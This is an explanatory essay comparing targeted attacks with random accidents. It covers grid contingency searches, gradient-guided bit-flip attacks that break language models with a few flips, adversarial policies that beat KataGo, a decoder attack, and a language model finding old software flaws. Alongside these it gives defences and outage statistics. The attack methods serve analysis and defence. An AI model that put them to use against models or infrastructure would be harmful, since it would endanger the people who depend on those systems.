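Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America, with 29,261 nodes in all, and removed ten nodes from each area, chosen in several ways. In their model, a line disconnects after five seconds at 50% above its limit, and sooner if the overload is worse. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of demand on average. Removing ten random nodes blacked out 20%, and removing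 the ten that carried the least power blacked out 5%.

Losing ten random nodes, little more than 1% of an average area, blacked out a fifth of demand. In Albert and colleagues' network with hubs, by contrast, a random loss of 5% of nodes had no effect on path length. Cascades make random failures much worse, so the attack did only 3.6 times as much damage as random loss. This comparison assumes that ten nodes fail together, which rarely happens unless an attacker arranges it.

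In 2009, Wang and Rong argued that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage, a claim that attracted the attention of government and the press. Their model assumed that a failed node passes its load to its nearest neighbours. In a simulation where power followed the laws of physics, those attacks were the least harmful of all, although Hines and colleagues note that they didn't measure load in quite the same way as Wang and Rong.

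Measures of connectivity captured the broad trend but predicted individual blackouts poorly. The correlation between the size of a blackout and the loss of connections to generators was 0.48 over all the simulations and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut fewer than 10% of those connections caused very large blackouts. The most damaging attack also depended on which of the study's three measures was used. It targeted nodes with high betweenness when damage was measured by path length, nodes with high degree when measured by lost connections, and nodes that carry the most power when measured by the size of simulated blackouts. An attacker with a map of the grid but no data on its power flows would still do more damage than random failures, but would probably not find the most damaging targets.

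### One dangerous pair in 12,476

Grid operators normally run their systems so that the loss of any single component causes no further trouble, so the weak points are combinations of components, like the fatal pairs described earlier. In *A "Random Chemistry" Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, Eppstein and Hines (2012) searched for such combinations in a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers. They adjusted the model so that no single failure could start a major cascade, and counted a combination as dangerous if losing it cut off at least 10% of the grid's nodes from the main part.

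They found 336 dangerous pairs among about 4.19 million possible ones, or one in 12,476. About one in 150,000 triples was dangerous, not counting those that already contain a dangerous pair. By the exposure formula, about 8,600 random double failures would have an even chance of hitting a dangerous pair.

Eppstein and Hines's search is much faster than random search at finding a few components that cause a collapse when they fail together. It starts by failing 80 random components at once in the simulator, which usually causes a collapse. It then tries random halves of that group until one also causes a collapse, and repeats this with the smaller group. Below 20 components, it shrinks the group by a third at a time. When five are left, it tests them one by one and drops any that aren't needed to cause the collapse. On average, it took about 151 simulations to find a dangerous pair and 251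 to find a dangerous triple. They estimate that random search needs about 85 times as many simulations for pairs and 600 times as many for triples.

An ideal series of yes-or-no tests would need at least 14 simulations to single out one of those pairs, so there is room for improvement. Even so, adding safeguards hindered the random search far more, since going from pairs to triples made it twelve times as long and the guided search less than twice as long.

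Defenders can use the same shortcut to study accidents. In *Rapid Assessment, Visualization and Mitigation of Cascading Failure Risk in Power Systems*, Rezaei, Eppstein and Hines (2015) used it to estimate the risk of large blackouts about a hundred times faster than they could by simulating random failures, without measurable bias.

The danger in the Polish model was also highly concentrated. Only 192 of the 2,896 components appeared in any of the 336 dangerous pairs, and one component appeared in 112 of them. If that component is already out of service and nobody adjusts the grid to compensate, a random second failure has about a 1 in 26 chance of causing a major cascade, almost 500 times the chance for a random pair. An attacker who knows only this one component could get the same odds by disabling it and then choosing a second at random. The danger was less concentrated in larger combinations,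 where no component appeared in more than 17% of the dangerous triples found or more than 6% of the dangerous sets of four.

Simple shortcuts miss many of these combinations. Heavily loaded lines are good targets on average, but a dangerous set often includes both a large line and one that seems unimportant. Ignoring every component that carries less than 50 megawatts would miss 12% of the dangerous pairs, 49% of the triples and 83% of the sets of five. A standard method that predicts overloads without simulating the cascade flagged 186,428 pairs, of which only 220 were dangerous, and missed another 116 dangerous pairs. Attackers who want the worst combinations therefore need a working model of the grid as well as a list of its biggest lines.

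Attackers may also need to know how the grid is running that day. Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, note that the same two failures can be harmless when demand is low and critical when it is high. They trained a generative model to propose dangerous combinations of failures for the grid's current state. On four standard test grids with 14 to 118 nodes, the model found more severe cases than random sampling with the same number of full simulations. A fixed list of weak points goes out of date as demand, weather and maintenance change, which is as much a problem for defenders as for attackers.

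Even the worst cases that planners calculate may underestimate the damage from an attack. Chio, Sundar and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* that the usual models assume the grid settles into a new steady state after the first failures. Protective equipment can disconnect further components before operators have time to respond, so they count these failures as well as the ones the attacker causes directly. An attacker who can predict the cascade needs to disable fewer components, because the grid's protective equipment disconnects the rest.

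## How much more do targeted faults and inputs damage software and neural networks?

The damage gap can't exceed the number of places where an error could occur, so in a grid model with a few thousand components it is a few thousand at most. A neural network has far more such places, because it stores what it has learned as millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and a memory fault can change any bit of any weight.

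### Thirteen bits out of 93 million

Bits in a computer's memory flip by accident when radiation strikes a chip, the chip ages, or its operator lowers the voltage to save power. An attacker can flip them on purpose with Rowhammer, a technique in which a program activates some rows of memory so often that bits in nearby rows change.

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared chosen and random bit flips in ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its weights took up 93 million bits. The attack chose bits with the help of gradients, which show how strongly each weight affects the network's error. Flipping 13 chosen bits cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. On average, a chosen flip therefore reduced accuracy more than 500 times as much as a random one.

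This network stored its weights as small whole numbers, which limits how much flipping one bit can change a weight. Many networks instead use floating-point numbers, in which bits called the exponent set the number's scale. Rakin and colleagues found that a single random flip in an exponent can ruin such a network. The harm from random errors therefore depends partly on the number format.

### Random flips are occasionally catastrophic

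Even with whole-number weights, random bit flips sometimes do severe damage. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, giving each bit in its main weights a 0.03% chance of flipping. They measured damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. OPT-125M normally scores about 25, and they counted anything above 100 as a catastrophic failure. Most trials stayed close to normal, but 26 exceeded 100, and the worst reached 6,442.

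They then ran 1,000 trials at the same rate, which they intended as a stress test, on each of four larger models.

| Model | Average random flips per trial | Trials that failed | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 858,718 | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,335,297 | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15,542,041 | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15,660,334 | 3.4% | 32,500 |

All eight models Liu and Chen tested failed after 2 to 18 flips chosen using gradients. Even the smallest model in the table usually survived more than 47,000 times as many random flips.

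Liu and Chen traced some of the random failures to individual bits. Flipping one bit in OPT-125M raised its perplexity from 25 to about 2,500, and flipping one in Qwen2.5-7B raised it from 6 to about 428,000. These bits do so much damage because the network multiplies the weights they belong to by large activations, which are signals from the previous layer. In the affected layer of OPT-125M, most activations were between −0.2 and 0.2, but one channel reached about 6. A flip there could change the layer's output 30 times as much as the same flip elsewhere.

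The exposure formula gives a rough idea of how rare such bits are. If every failure of Qwen2.5-7B came from one fatal bit, a failure rate of 3.4% implies about 115 fatal bits among roughly 52 billion. A single random flip would then have about a 1 in 450 million chance of hitting one. (Some failures may have needed several flips together, in which case there are fewer fatal bits.)

The guided search never succeeded with fewer than two flips, even on the three models for which Liu and Chen had identified a single fatal bit. It was therefore far from ideal, and investigating random failures revealed better targets than the gradients did. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that the damage from one flip varies with how the bit is chosen. It also found that attackers may not need to search each system separately. Developers often build models that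 handle images on top of a public language model, and bits chosen on the language model alone cut the combined model's accuracy by at least half in the configurations tested.

### Spreading the damage out

If large activations make a few bits dangerous, spreading those activations out should help against both accidents and attacks. Liu and Chen's defence spreads each large activation across many channels and adjusts the weights so that the layer's output stays the same apart from rounding. With this defence, none of the random trials on the four larger models failed, and six of the eight models survived 100 guided flips. It now took between 1,906 and 12,197 flips to reproduce the effect of flipping one of the known fatal bits.

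A defence against attacks can also make accidents worse. RADAR, an older method, checks weights in groups of 512 and suppresses any group that seems corrupted. It protected several models better against the first few guided flips, but in the random trials it raised the failure rate to 100% on all four models. At the bit error rate in those trials, a group of 512 weights contains 1.2 flipped bits on average, so RADAR probably suppressed much of each model. Liu and Chen caution that the errors were unusually dense, and that the result doesn't show how well RADAR detects corruption in general.

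Error-correcting codes repair the damaged bits instead. They add check bits to each group of data bits, forming a codeword, and can repair up to a fixed number of errors in it. This suits random errors, which rarely pile up in one codeword, but an attacker's flips cluster on the most sensitive weights. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, used 500 chosen flips to attack a network that sorts pictures into ten categories and was protected by a code that could repair four errors per codeword. When each codeword covered neighbouring weights, 22 codewords received more than four errors, one of them received 14, and accuracy fell to 10.1%, about the level of guessing. When a secret key was used to scatter the weights among codewords, the same flips put no more than three errors in any codeword, and accuracy was 94.9%.

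The key spreads the attacker's flips across the codewords almost at random, and the code corrects random errors very well. With a stronger code that could repair 12 errors, the same type of network still scored 93.1% when 12% of the bits in its protected layers had flipped at random, compared with about 95% without errors. That test assumed that the layers holding the check bits had no errors.

The protection against attacks has further limits. On a version of the network trained on a larger collection of photographs, the code repaired every codeword, but accuracy was still only 1.5%, because the code covered 10% of the weights and the attack also hit the rest. The protection is also weaker against an attacker who knows the layout of the codewords. On a small language model, such an attacker needed about 600 flips to do the damage that 26 had done without the defence. When a secret key scattered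 the weights, the code repaired every attack of up to 1,300 flips by attackers without the key. An attacker with the key could overload codewords again, though the same number of flips did less damage than before.

### Bad luck on demand in a quantum computer

An attacker can do damage with ordinary faults if it can choose which ones occur. *Fooling the Decoder* (Lenssen and Paler, 2025) tested this on the software that corrects errors in a simulated quantum computer. Errors are so common in quantum hardware that engineers spread one unit of information, a logical qubit, over many physical qubits. Regular measurements reveal traces of errors, and a program called a decoder works out the corrections. Lenssen and Paler attacked DeepQ, a decoder trained by trial and error. With 25 physical qubits and an error rate of 0.1%, DeepQ normally preserves the information for about 100,000 measurement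 cycles.

In each round of the attack, Lenssen and Paler drew 32 samples from the ordinary noise, scored them with DeepQ's function for estimating how well its corrections will turn out, and applied the sample with the lowest score. The average lifetime fell from about 100,000 cycles to 60. A typical attack took 12 rounds, 384 samples and 1.23 seconds. The samples they applied rarely contained more than one error, so the attack didn't work by overwhelming the decoder with noise.

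Keeping the worst of 32 samples takes five bits of selection, so 12 rounds take 60 bits. By chance, noise would be this unfavourable 12 times in a row about once in 10^18 runs. Lenssen and Paler conclude that selection made failure about 13 orders of magnitude more likely, but this seems far too high, because ordinary noise can destroy the information early in many other ways. At one failure per 100,000 cycles, about 6 runs in 10,000 fail within 60 cycles without any attack. The search shortened the average lifetime by a factor of about 1,700, or a little over three orders of magnitude. This is a very large effect, but far below the ceiling of 2^60 for 60 bits of selection.

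The same procedure can also protect the information. At a higher error rate of 0.6%, keeping the best-scoring of two samples gave an average lifetime of 302 cycles, and keeping the best of four gave 4,482. This confirms that DeepQ's scores track how hard the errors are to correct.

The attack succeeded even though DeepQ corrected all single errors and 99.5% of double errors, and coped fairly well when the noise varied over time or between qubits. Lenssen and Paler found that the attack's errors clustered around the centre of the grid of qubits. But when they concentrated random noise there, it did little harm unless they made it much stronger. The attack evidently depended on the order in which errors arrived as well as on their location. A random process biased towards a system's weak area can therefore miss most of what a search finds.

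Nobody is known to be able to carry out this attack on a real machine, because it requires choosing which physical errors occur. Lenssen and Paler know of no component in current quantum computers that would allow this. The search also takes seconds, while a real decoder has only microseconds to work. Their tests left out measurement errors. They also covered only one simple decoder, and more advanced ones may not share the weakness.

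### Why each new software flaw costs more to find

Some software flaws appear only on inputs so unusual that chance almost never produces them. Fuzzing looks for flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. A blackbox fuzzer uses no information about the program's code. A greybox fuzzer records which parts of the code each input runs, then keeps and further alters the inputs that reach new parts, so it can build on partial success. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) also describes whitebox fuzzing, which analyses the code and calculates inputs that will follow particular paths through it.

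In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied two popular greybox fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. On a set of 25 programs with known flaws, 512 machines could find in less than a minute what one machine found in nearly six hours. But finding additional flaws in the same time took exponentially more machines. In Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did. Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the times in their recorded runs. They assumed that coordinating the machines takes no extra computing, so the real amount needed would be higher.

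Their explanation applies the exposure formula to each flaw and adds up the results to get the expected number of flaws found. Suppose one in a thousand random inputs triggers a program's first flaw, one in ten thousand triggers its second, one in a hundred thousand triggers its third, and so on. Finding each new flaw then takes about ten times as many inputs as finding the one before. Strictly, the formula describes only blackbox fuzzers, but the measurements show much the same pattern for greybox ones.

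Testing and everyday use tend to reveal the flaws that are easiest to trigger, and programmers then fix them. This affects the gap between accidents and attacks, because the flaws left in an old, heavily tested program are mostly ones that chance rarely reaches but a different kind of search may still find.

### A sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses to process video, is one of the most heavily tested programs in the world. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a flaw in it dating from 2010. Every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw until Claude Mythos Preview, a language model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic, found it.

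FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mark positions that don't belong to any slice. Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so no slice gets that number. If a frame has 65,536 slices, one of them is numbered 65,535, and FFmpeg treats an empty position as part of the picture. It then writes data outside the memory it should be using and crashes.

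An ordinary video would never trigger this flaw, and random changes to a video file would be very unlikely to. A greybox fuzzer probably gets little useful feedback as it adds slices, because the ten-thousandth slice runs much the same code as the tenth. The language model could read the code, guess what might be wrong and run the program to check. It also rated each source file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the researchers started with the highest-rated files. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important flaws.

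The FFmpeg flaw isn't critical. An attacker could write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn this into a working attack. So a flaw can be almost impossible to hit by chance and still do little damage.

The model also found a more serious flaw, 27 years old, in the operating system OpenBSD. It required two mistakes together, like the fatal pairs in a power grid. One was a missing check, usually harmless, and the other was a faulty step that normal network traffic could never reach. Combined, they let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full set of 1,000 runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

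Better searching increased the severity of the worst results more than the number of results. Carlini and colleagues tested models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash at each on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and only one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those two levels, a little over twice as many. It also took full control of ten programs, the highest level on the scale, which Opus 4.6 never did.

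### Beating a superhuman Go program

An opponent trained to beat a system can find weaknesses that extensive ordinary play doesn't reveal. KataGo is a superhuman program for the board game Go that learned mainly by playing against itself. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an adversary, another program, specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), even though amateur players could easily beat the adversary.

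An ordinary opponent that weak would have almost no chance against KataGo. The trained opponent won by steering games towards positions in which a group of stones forms a ring. KataGo badly misjudges these positions, rating the group as safe until it is too late to save it. Self-play did not remove this weakness, probably because games between two copies of KataGo seldom reach such positions, so it had little chance to learn from them.

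The trained opponent could still beat KataGo when KataGo examined as many as ten million positions per move. Finding the weakness required a computer search, but one of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to create these positions without a computer's help. He won convincingly against several superhuman programs, including ones the search hadn't targeted.

KataGo's developer then added positions from the attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers resumed training an earlier opponent against the updated program, and it won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. The developer added positions from the new attacks in February 2024. The researchers then trained another opponent, which won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

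These win rates are well below 97%, so the extra training made KataGo harder to beat. But the new opponents still won by capturing rings of stones, with differently shaped groups inside them that human players handle easily. The training protected KataGo much better against the examples it had trained on than against similar ones found by a new search.

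## How do accidents reach the weakest points without searching for them?

KataGo's trouble with rings of stones seldom showed up in ordinary play, so it took a search to expose it. Accidents can reach many other weak points without a search. This can happen because errors are frequent, one cause disables several safeguards at once, hidden faults accumulate until an ordinary disturbance triggers them, or years of small savings have reduced the safety margin.

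### One spade and a country's Internet

On 28 March 2011, a 75-year-old woman was looking for scrap metal near the village of Ksani, north of Tbilisi. According to Georgia's interior ministry, she cut a fibre-optic cable that ran on to Armenia. The cable's owner, Georgian Railway Telecom, said that 90% of private and corporate Internet users in Armenia lost access for nearly 12 hours, as AFP's *Scavenging pensioner 'cut off Georgia-Armenia Internet'* (2011) reported. Other accounts give a shorter outage, including Mail & Guardian's *Georgian woman cuts off web access to Armenia* (2011), which puts it at up to five hours.

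The ministry said she cut the cable to steal it, while the Mail & Guardian called the cut accidental. She told a television channel that she wasn't guilty, according to The Moscow Times' *75-Year-Old 'Shut Off' Internet* (2011). Nobody in any of these versions chose the cable for the damage its loss would do. A scavenger's score S is scrap value, which has nothing to do with how many people depend on a cable. Even the scrap value of a fibre-optic cable is low, because it carries signals through glass instead of copper.

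The owner told AFP that the cable had robust protection and that such incidents were extremely rare, but another scavenger had damaged it in 2009. *Copper scavenger cuts Armenia's Internet* (Shahrigian, 2013) describes digging up old copper cable as a common way to earn money in former Soviet republics. When many people dig, an accident can be very unlikely on each dig and still be likely over a few years. Suppose people dig 5,000 holes a year near the line, and one hole in 10,000 hits the cable. The exposure formula then gives a 39% chance of at least one cut in a year. The average would be one cut every two years, which happens to be the interval between the two reported incidents.

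A long cable is easy to cut by accident and hard to guard, because digging anywhere along its route can hit it. The company's cables ran for 600 kilometres, according to The Moscow Times. Counting components can make such an accident seem less likely than it is, because a network map shows the cable as one link among many, and an error that picked links at random would seldom pick it. Shahrigian describes the cable as one of two that brought the Internet to Armenia from Georgia, and the other evidently couldn't take over most of the traffic.

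### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a system has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion uses. Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as the loss of a shared power supply or a mistake in the maintenance manual. Engineers call these common-cause failures. They happen once in 20,000 uses (0.05 × 0.001), so all three safeguards fail together 50,000 times as often as they would if they failed independently.

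The usual improvements then help much less than they seem to. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness leaves joint failure at 1 in 20,000. If 5% of failures still have a shared cause, making each safeguard ten times as reliable makes joint failure only ten times rarer instead of a thousand times. Even if only one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, the three safeguards fail together once in a million uses.

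The measured share of failures that disable two components together can be well below 5%. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from US nuclear plants to estimate that when electrically driven pumps fail to start, two fail together in 1.07% of cases. The share rises to 3.47% when the cause is environmental, such as heat, smoke or debris. If each pump in a pair fails to start once in 1,000 tries, then at the 1.07% share both fail together about once in 47,000 tries, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

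The earlier estimate of about 23 million triple faults for an even chance of collapse assumed that each fault hit three components at random. A common cause removes much of the protection that this randomness provides, because a single random event can disable exactly the components meant to back one another up.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same blind spots

Separate power supplies and separate rooms remove many shared causes of failure in hardware. Engineers had hoped that using separate programmers would do the same for software. N-version programming applies the majority vote that Rushby describes to several people's versions of the same program. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

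Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 trial inputs, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Most were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

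But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared failures. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both.

The programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which they do when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Because of this, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

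Voting among three programs still made failure about 18 times rarer. In Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the average failure rate is about 1 in 1,400 for a single program and 1 in 25,000 for a vote among three. Given the individual failure rates, programs that failed independently would have brought the vote's rate down to roughly 1 in 900,000, making failure more than 600 times rarer than with a single program.

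Critics led by Algirdas Avižienis, whose taxonomy of faults appeared earlier, argued that a more rigorous development method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. They also found that programs could fail together because the same inputs triggered mistakes that seemed unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. Programmers who work separately can't copy one another, but they still face the same difficult cases. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with them.

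### Faults that wait for a trigger

Safeguards that fail at different times can also be down together if nobody notices the earlier failures. The psychologist James Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. People working directly with the system open some of the holes through slips and broken rules. Designers or managers created other, latent holes long before, and these do no harm until something else goes wrong. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

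Holes in a system's defences are far more likely to line up when faults go unnoticed and unrepaired, as in the earlier example of the fatal pairs. Several layers of defence make such faults harder to notice, because breaching one layer has no immediate visible effect while the others hold (Rasmussen, 1997, *Risk management in a dynamic society*).

The sociologist Charles Perrow put more weight on how a system's parts affect one another. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that the trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because he thought some were bound to happen, however careful the operators were.

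The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 has most of these features. It cut power to more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found a combination of several key factors and no single root cause. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the operators had calculated that morning that the grid was secure against the loss of any single component.

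The problem was high voltage, which generators and some other devices can hold down by absorbing reactive power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes several weaknesses that were already in place, none of which would have caused a collapse alone. Spanish rules let the main grid reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, which left little or no margin. Some plants had protective equipment that disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less whenever they produced less, even if the voltage was rising.

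Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage. Shunt reactors help hold voltage down, but some had disconnected while the swings were pulling the voltage low. Operators had to reconnect them by hand, and at 12:32 about 42% of the reactors' capacity was still disconnected.

Then several large renewable plants cut their output and absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose. A transformer near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, and larger losses followed within 20 seconds. Each loss reduced absorption further, which raised the voltage and made the next loss more likely. Within half a minute of the Granada failure, the Iberian grid had lost its last connection to France and collapsed. Automatic defences disconnected customers as intended, but they were designed mainly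 for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and had no effective way to stop the voltage rising.

Rising voltage acts on many plants at once, and the generators with the lowest disconnection thresholds tend to drop out first, which increases the strain on the rest. Physical stress can therefore expose some of a system's weakest points without anyone comparing targets. It is uncertain how far this explains the start of the Iberian cascade. At least ten disconnections broke the rules, but the panel couldn't establish the cause of most of the early ones, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026).

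Perrow's account fits the speed of the collapse and the remedy that created a new problem, but his idea that such accidents are bound to happen fits less well. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and ENTSO-E considers the solutions already technically feasible. The combination was also not entirely new, since Power Magazine reports that the panel found very similar root causes in a 2024 incident in southeast Europe.

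### Savings that use up the margin

Chance alone is unlikely to wear down many safeguards at the same time. Rasmussen argued that everyday pressure to save money and effort does it instead. In his model, an organisation can work in many ways, as long as it stays in business, keeps the workload acceptable to its staff, and stays safe. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods. These pressures move the work away from financial failure and excessive workload, and towards the limit of what is safe.

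He drew on court reports from several disasters, including the chemical accident at Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. In his view, these accidents did not come from independent errors that happened to coincide. His diagram of the ferry accident includes added equipment, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, a transfer to a different route and pressure to save time. People in separate departments and companies were each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could easily see how their decisions combined.

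Suppose a ferry's crew makes a check before every sailing that finds a dangerous fault once in 2,000 sailings. If they stop checking, they have a 90% chance of making 200 trips without meeting the fault, and each uneventful trip seems to confirm that the check was a waste of time. If the check had caught something every week, they would soon have brought it back. Keeping whatever saves time without visible trouble is a form of selection, and it tends to remove the safeguards against rare disasters first. Its score S is time saved, but it favours changes that raise the possible loss L.

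The final slip can still be random, but drift changes q, the share of places where a random error does great damage. If q rises from 1% to 10%, 7 errors give an even chance of hitting a weak point, instead of 69. Rasmussen accordingly thought that preventing the particular slip behind an accident would achieve little, because another slip would probably have triggered it at some other time. Such an accident is partly the product of an optimization, even though nobody intended harm or chose when it would happen.

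Drift can also undo safety improvements. Rasmussen warned that when engineers widen the gap between normal work and loss of control, people are likely to adapt by working closer to the new limit. He preferred to make the limit visible and let people practise coping near it. Safety campaigns can also counter drift, but only while they last.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift he described. This shows that the account is consistent, but the simulation assumes the pressures he proposed, so it can't show how strong they are in real companies.

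### Do we only remember the extreme cases?

The cable in Georgia made international news because cutting it took most of a country offline. Thousands of other people have dug for scrap without anyone writing about it. Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Iberian blackout are also famous because they were so severe. We can't use cases known for their severity to estimate how often accidents reach weak points or how much harm an average accident does. Nor can we use them to compare accidents with attacks, which people remember for the same reason. Answering those questions requires loss statistics, which also count small events.

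But even with this objection, one well-documented example is enough to prove that an accident can reach a weak point without a search. Which accidents people remember also has no effect on how exposure and shared causes change the odds of reaching one.

This objection applies most strongly to drift. Rasmussen himself observed that people almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by working exactly to the rules. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, and they could probably find signs of drift just as easily. To show that drift makes accidents more likely, researchers would need to compare organisations that had disasters with others that drifted just as far without one, and a list of famous disasters doesn't include the second group.

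The evidence for common causes is much stronger because it comes from systematic counts, not just a few memorable disasters. Knight and Leveson counted failures across all of their million inputs, including the many on which nothing went wrong. Nuclear regulators also systematically record partial failures that never became disasters. Ma and colleagues report 405 common-cause events at US plants between 1997 and 2020, of which 69 were complete failures. The average fell from 33 events a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020.

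## Have recorded accidents done less damage than recorded attacks?

Recorded attacks have usually done more damage per event than recorded accidents, but mostly less than ten times as much. In some years, the average accident did more damage. The shares of total damage vary even more between datasets. Accidents cause most of the service hours lost by European telecom users, while crime accounts for nearly all the losses that cyber insurers record.

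### Telecom outages

Telecom companies in Europe must report serious incidents to national regulators, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) sorts these incidents by cause and measures the loss in user hours, the number of people affected multiplied by the length of the outage. Dividing the user hours by the number of incidents gives the average size of an incident.

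| Cause | Incidents, 2024 | User hours lost, 2024 | Average per incident, 2024 | Average per incident, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 548 million | 4.8 million | 35.8 million |
| Human errors | 35 | 402 million | 11.5 million | 5.7 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 605 million | 24.2 million | 6.0 million |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 184 million | 12.3 million | 13.4 million |

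If the first three rows count as accidents, the average attack caused half as many lost user hours as the average accident in 2023 and 1.4 times as many in 2024. The attacks hardly changed, but faulty software changes and updates caused 2,731 million lost user hours in 2023, 70% of the total, and only about a fifth as many in 2024. Attacks caused 5% of all lost hours in 2023 and 11% in 2024.

Cut cables allow a closer comparison, because the same kind of component fails in both cases. In 2024, human error led to 14 cable cuts, with an average loss of about 1.2 million user hours. Seven malicious cuts led to an average loss of about 8.7 million, seven times as much. Location may explain part of the difference, since a fifth of the malicious incidents affected submarine cables, while nearly a third of the human errors affected underground ones. But with only seven malicious cuts, one large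 outage could account for most of the gap. Users lost 216 million hours in total when natural events cut cables, more than three times the total for malicious cuts.

Hardly any of these attackers looked for rare flaws. Arson, cable cutting and cable theft caused almost all the hours lost to malicious actions in 2024. A cable thief, like the scavenger in Georgia, chooses a cable for its resale value. From 2012 to 2024, nearly half of the malicious incidents were denial-of-service attacks, and only 2% exploited a vulnerability.

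The telecom figures work best for comparing yearly totals for major outages. They are less useful for comparing single events, because only significant incidents are reported to ENISA. A router that fails while its spare takes over seldom enters the statistics (only 2 of the 188 incidents reported for 2024 were classed as affecting redundancy). The average accident in the table is therefore a serious one, which makes accidents look more like attacks than they are.

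### One bad year in thirteen

ENISA also publishes incident data for other sectors, including health, energy, banking and public administration. From 2012 to 2024, malicious actions cost an average of 13.4 million user hours per incident. System failures, human errors and external events together averaged 7.9 million. (An incident with several causes appears under each of them.)

That makes the average attack 1.7 times as damaging as the average accident, but 2022 accounts for 63% of the hours lost to attacks. Without that year, the averages are nearly equal, at 6.0 million hours for attacks and 6.2 million for accidents.

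In 2025, malicious incidents outnumbered accidents for the first time, by 941 to 842. But the average accident caused about 246,000 lost user hours, more than ten times the average attack's 23,000 or so.

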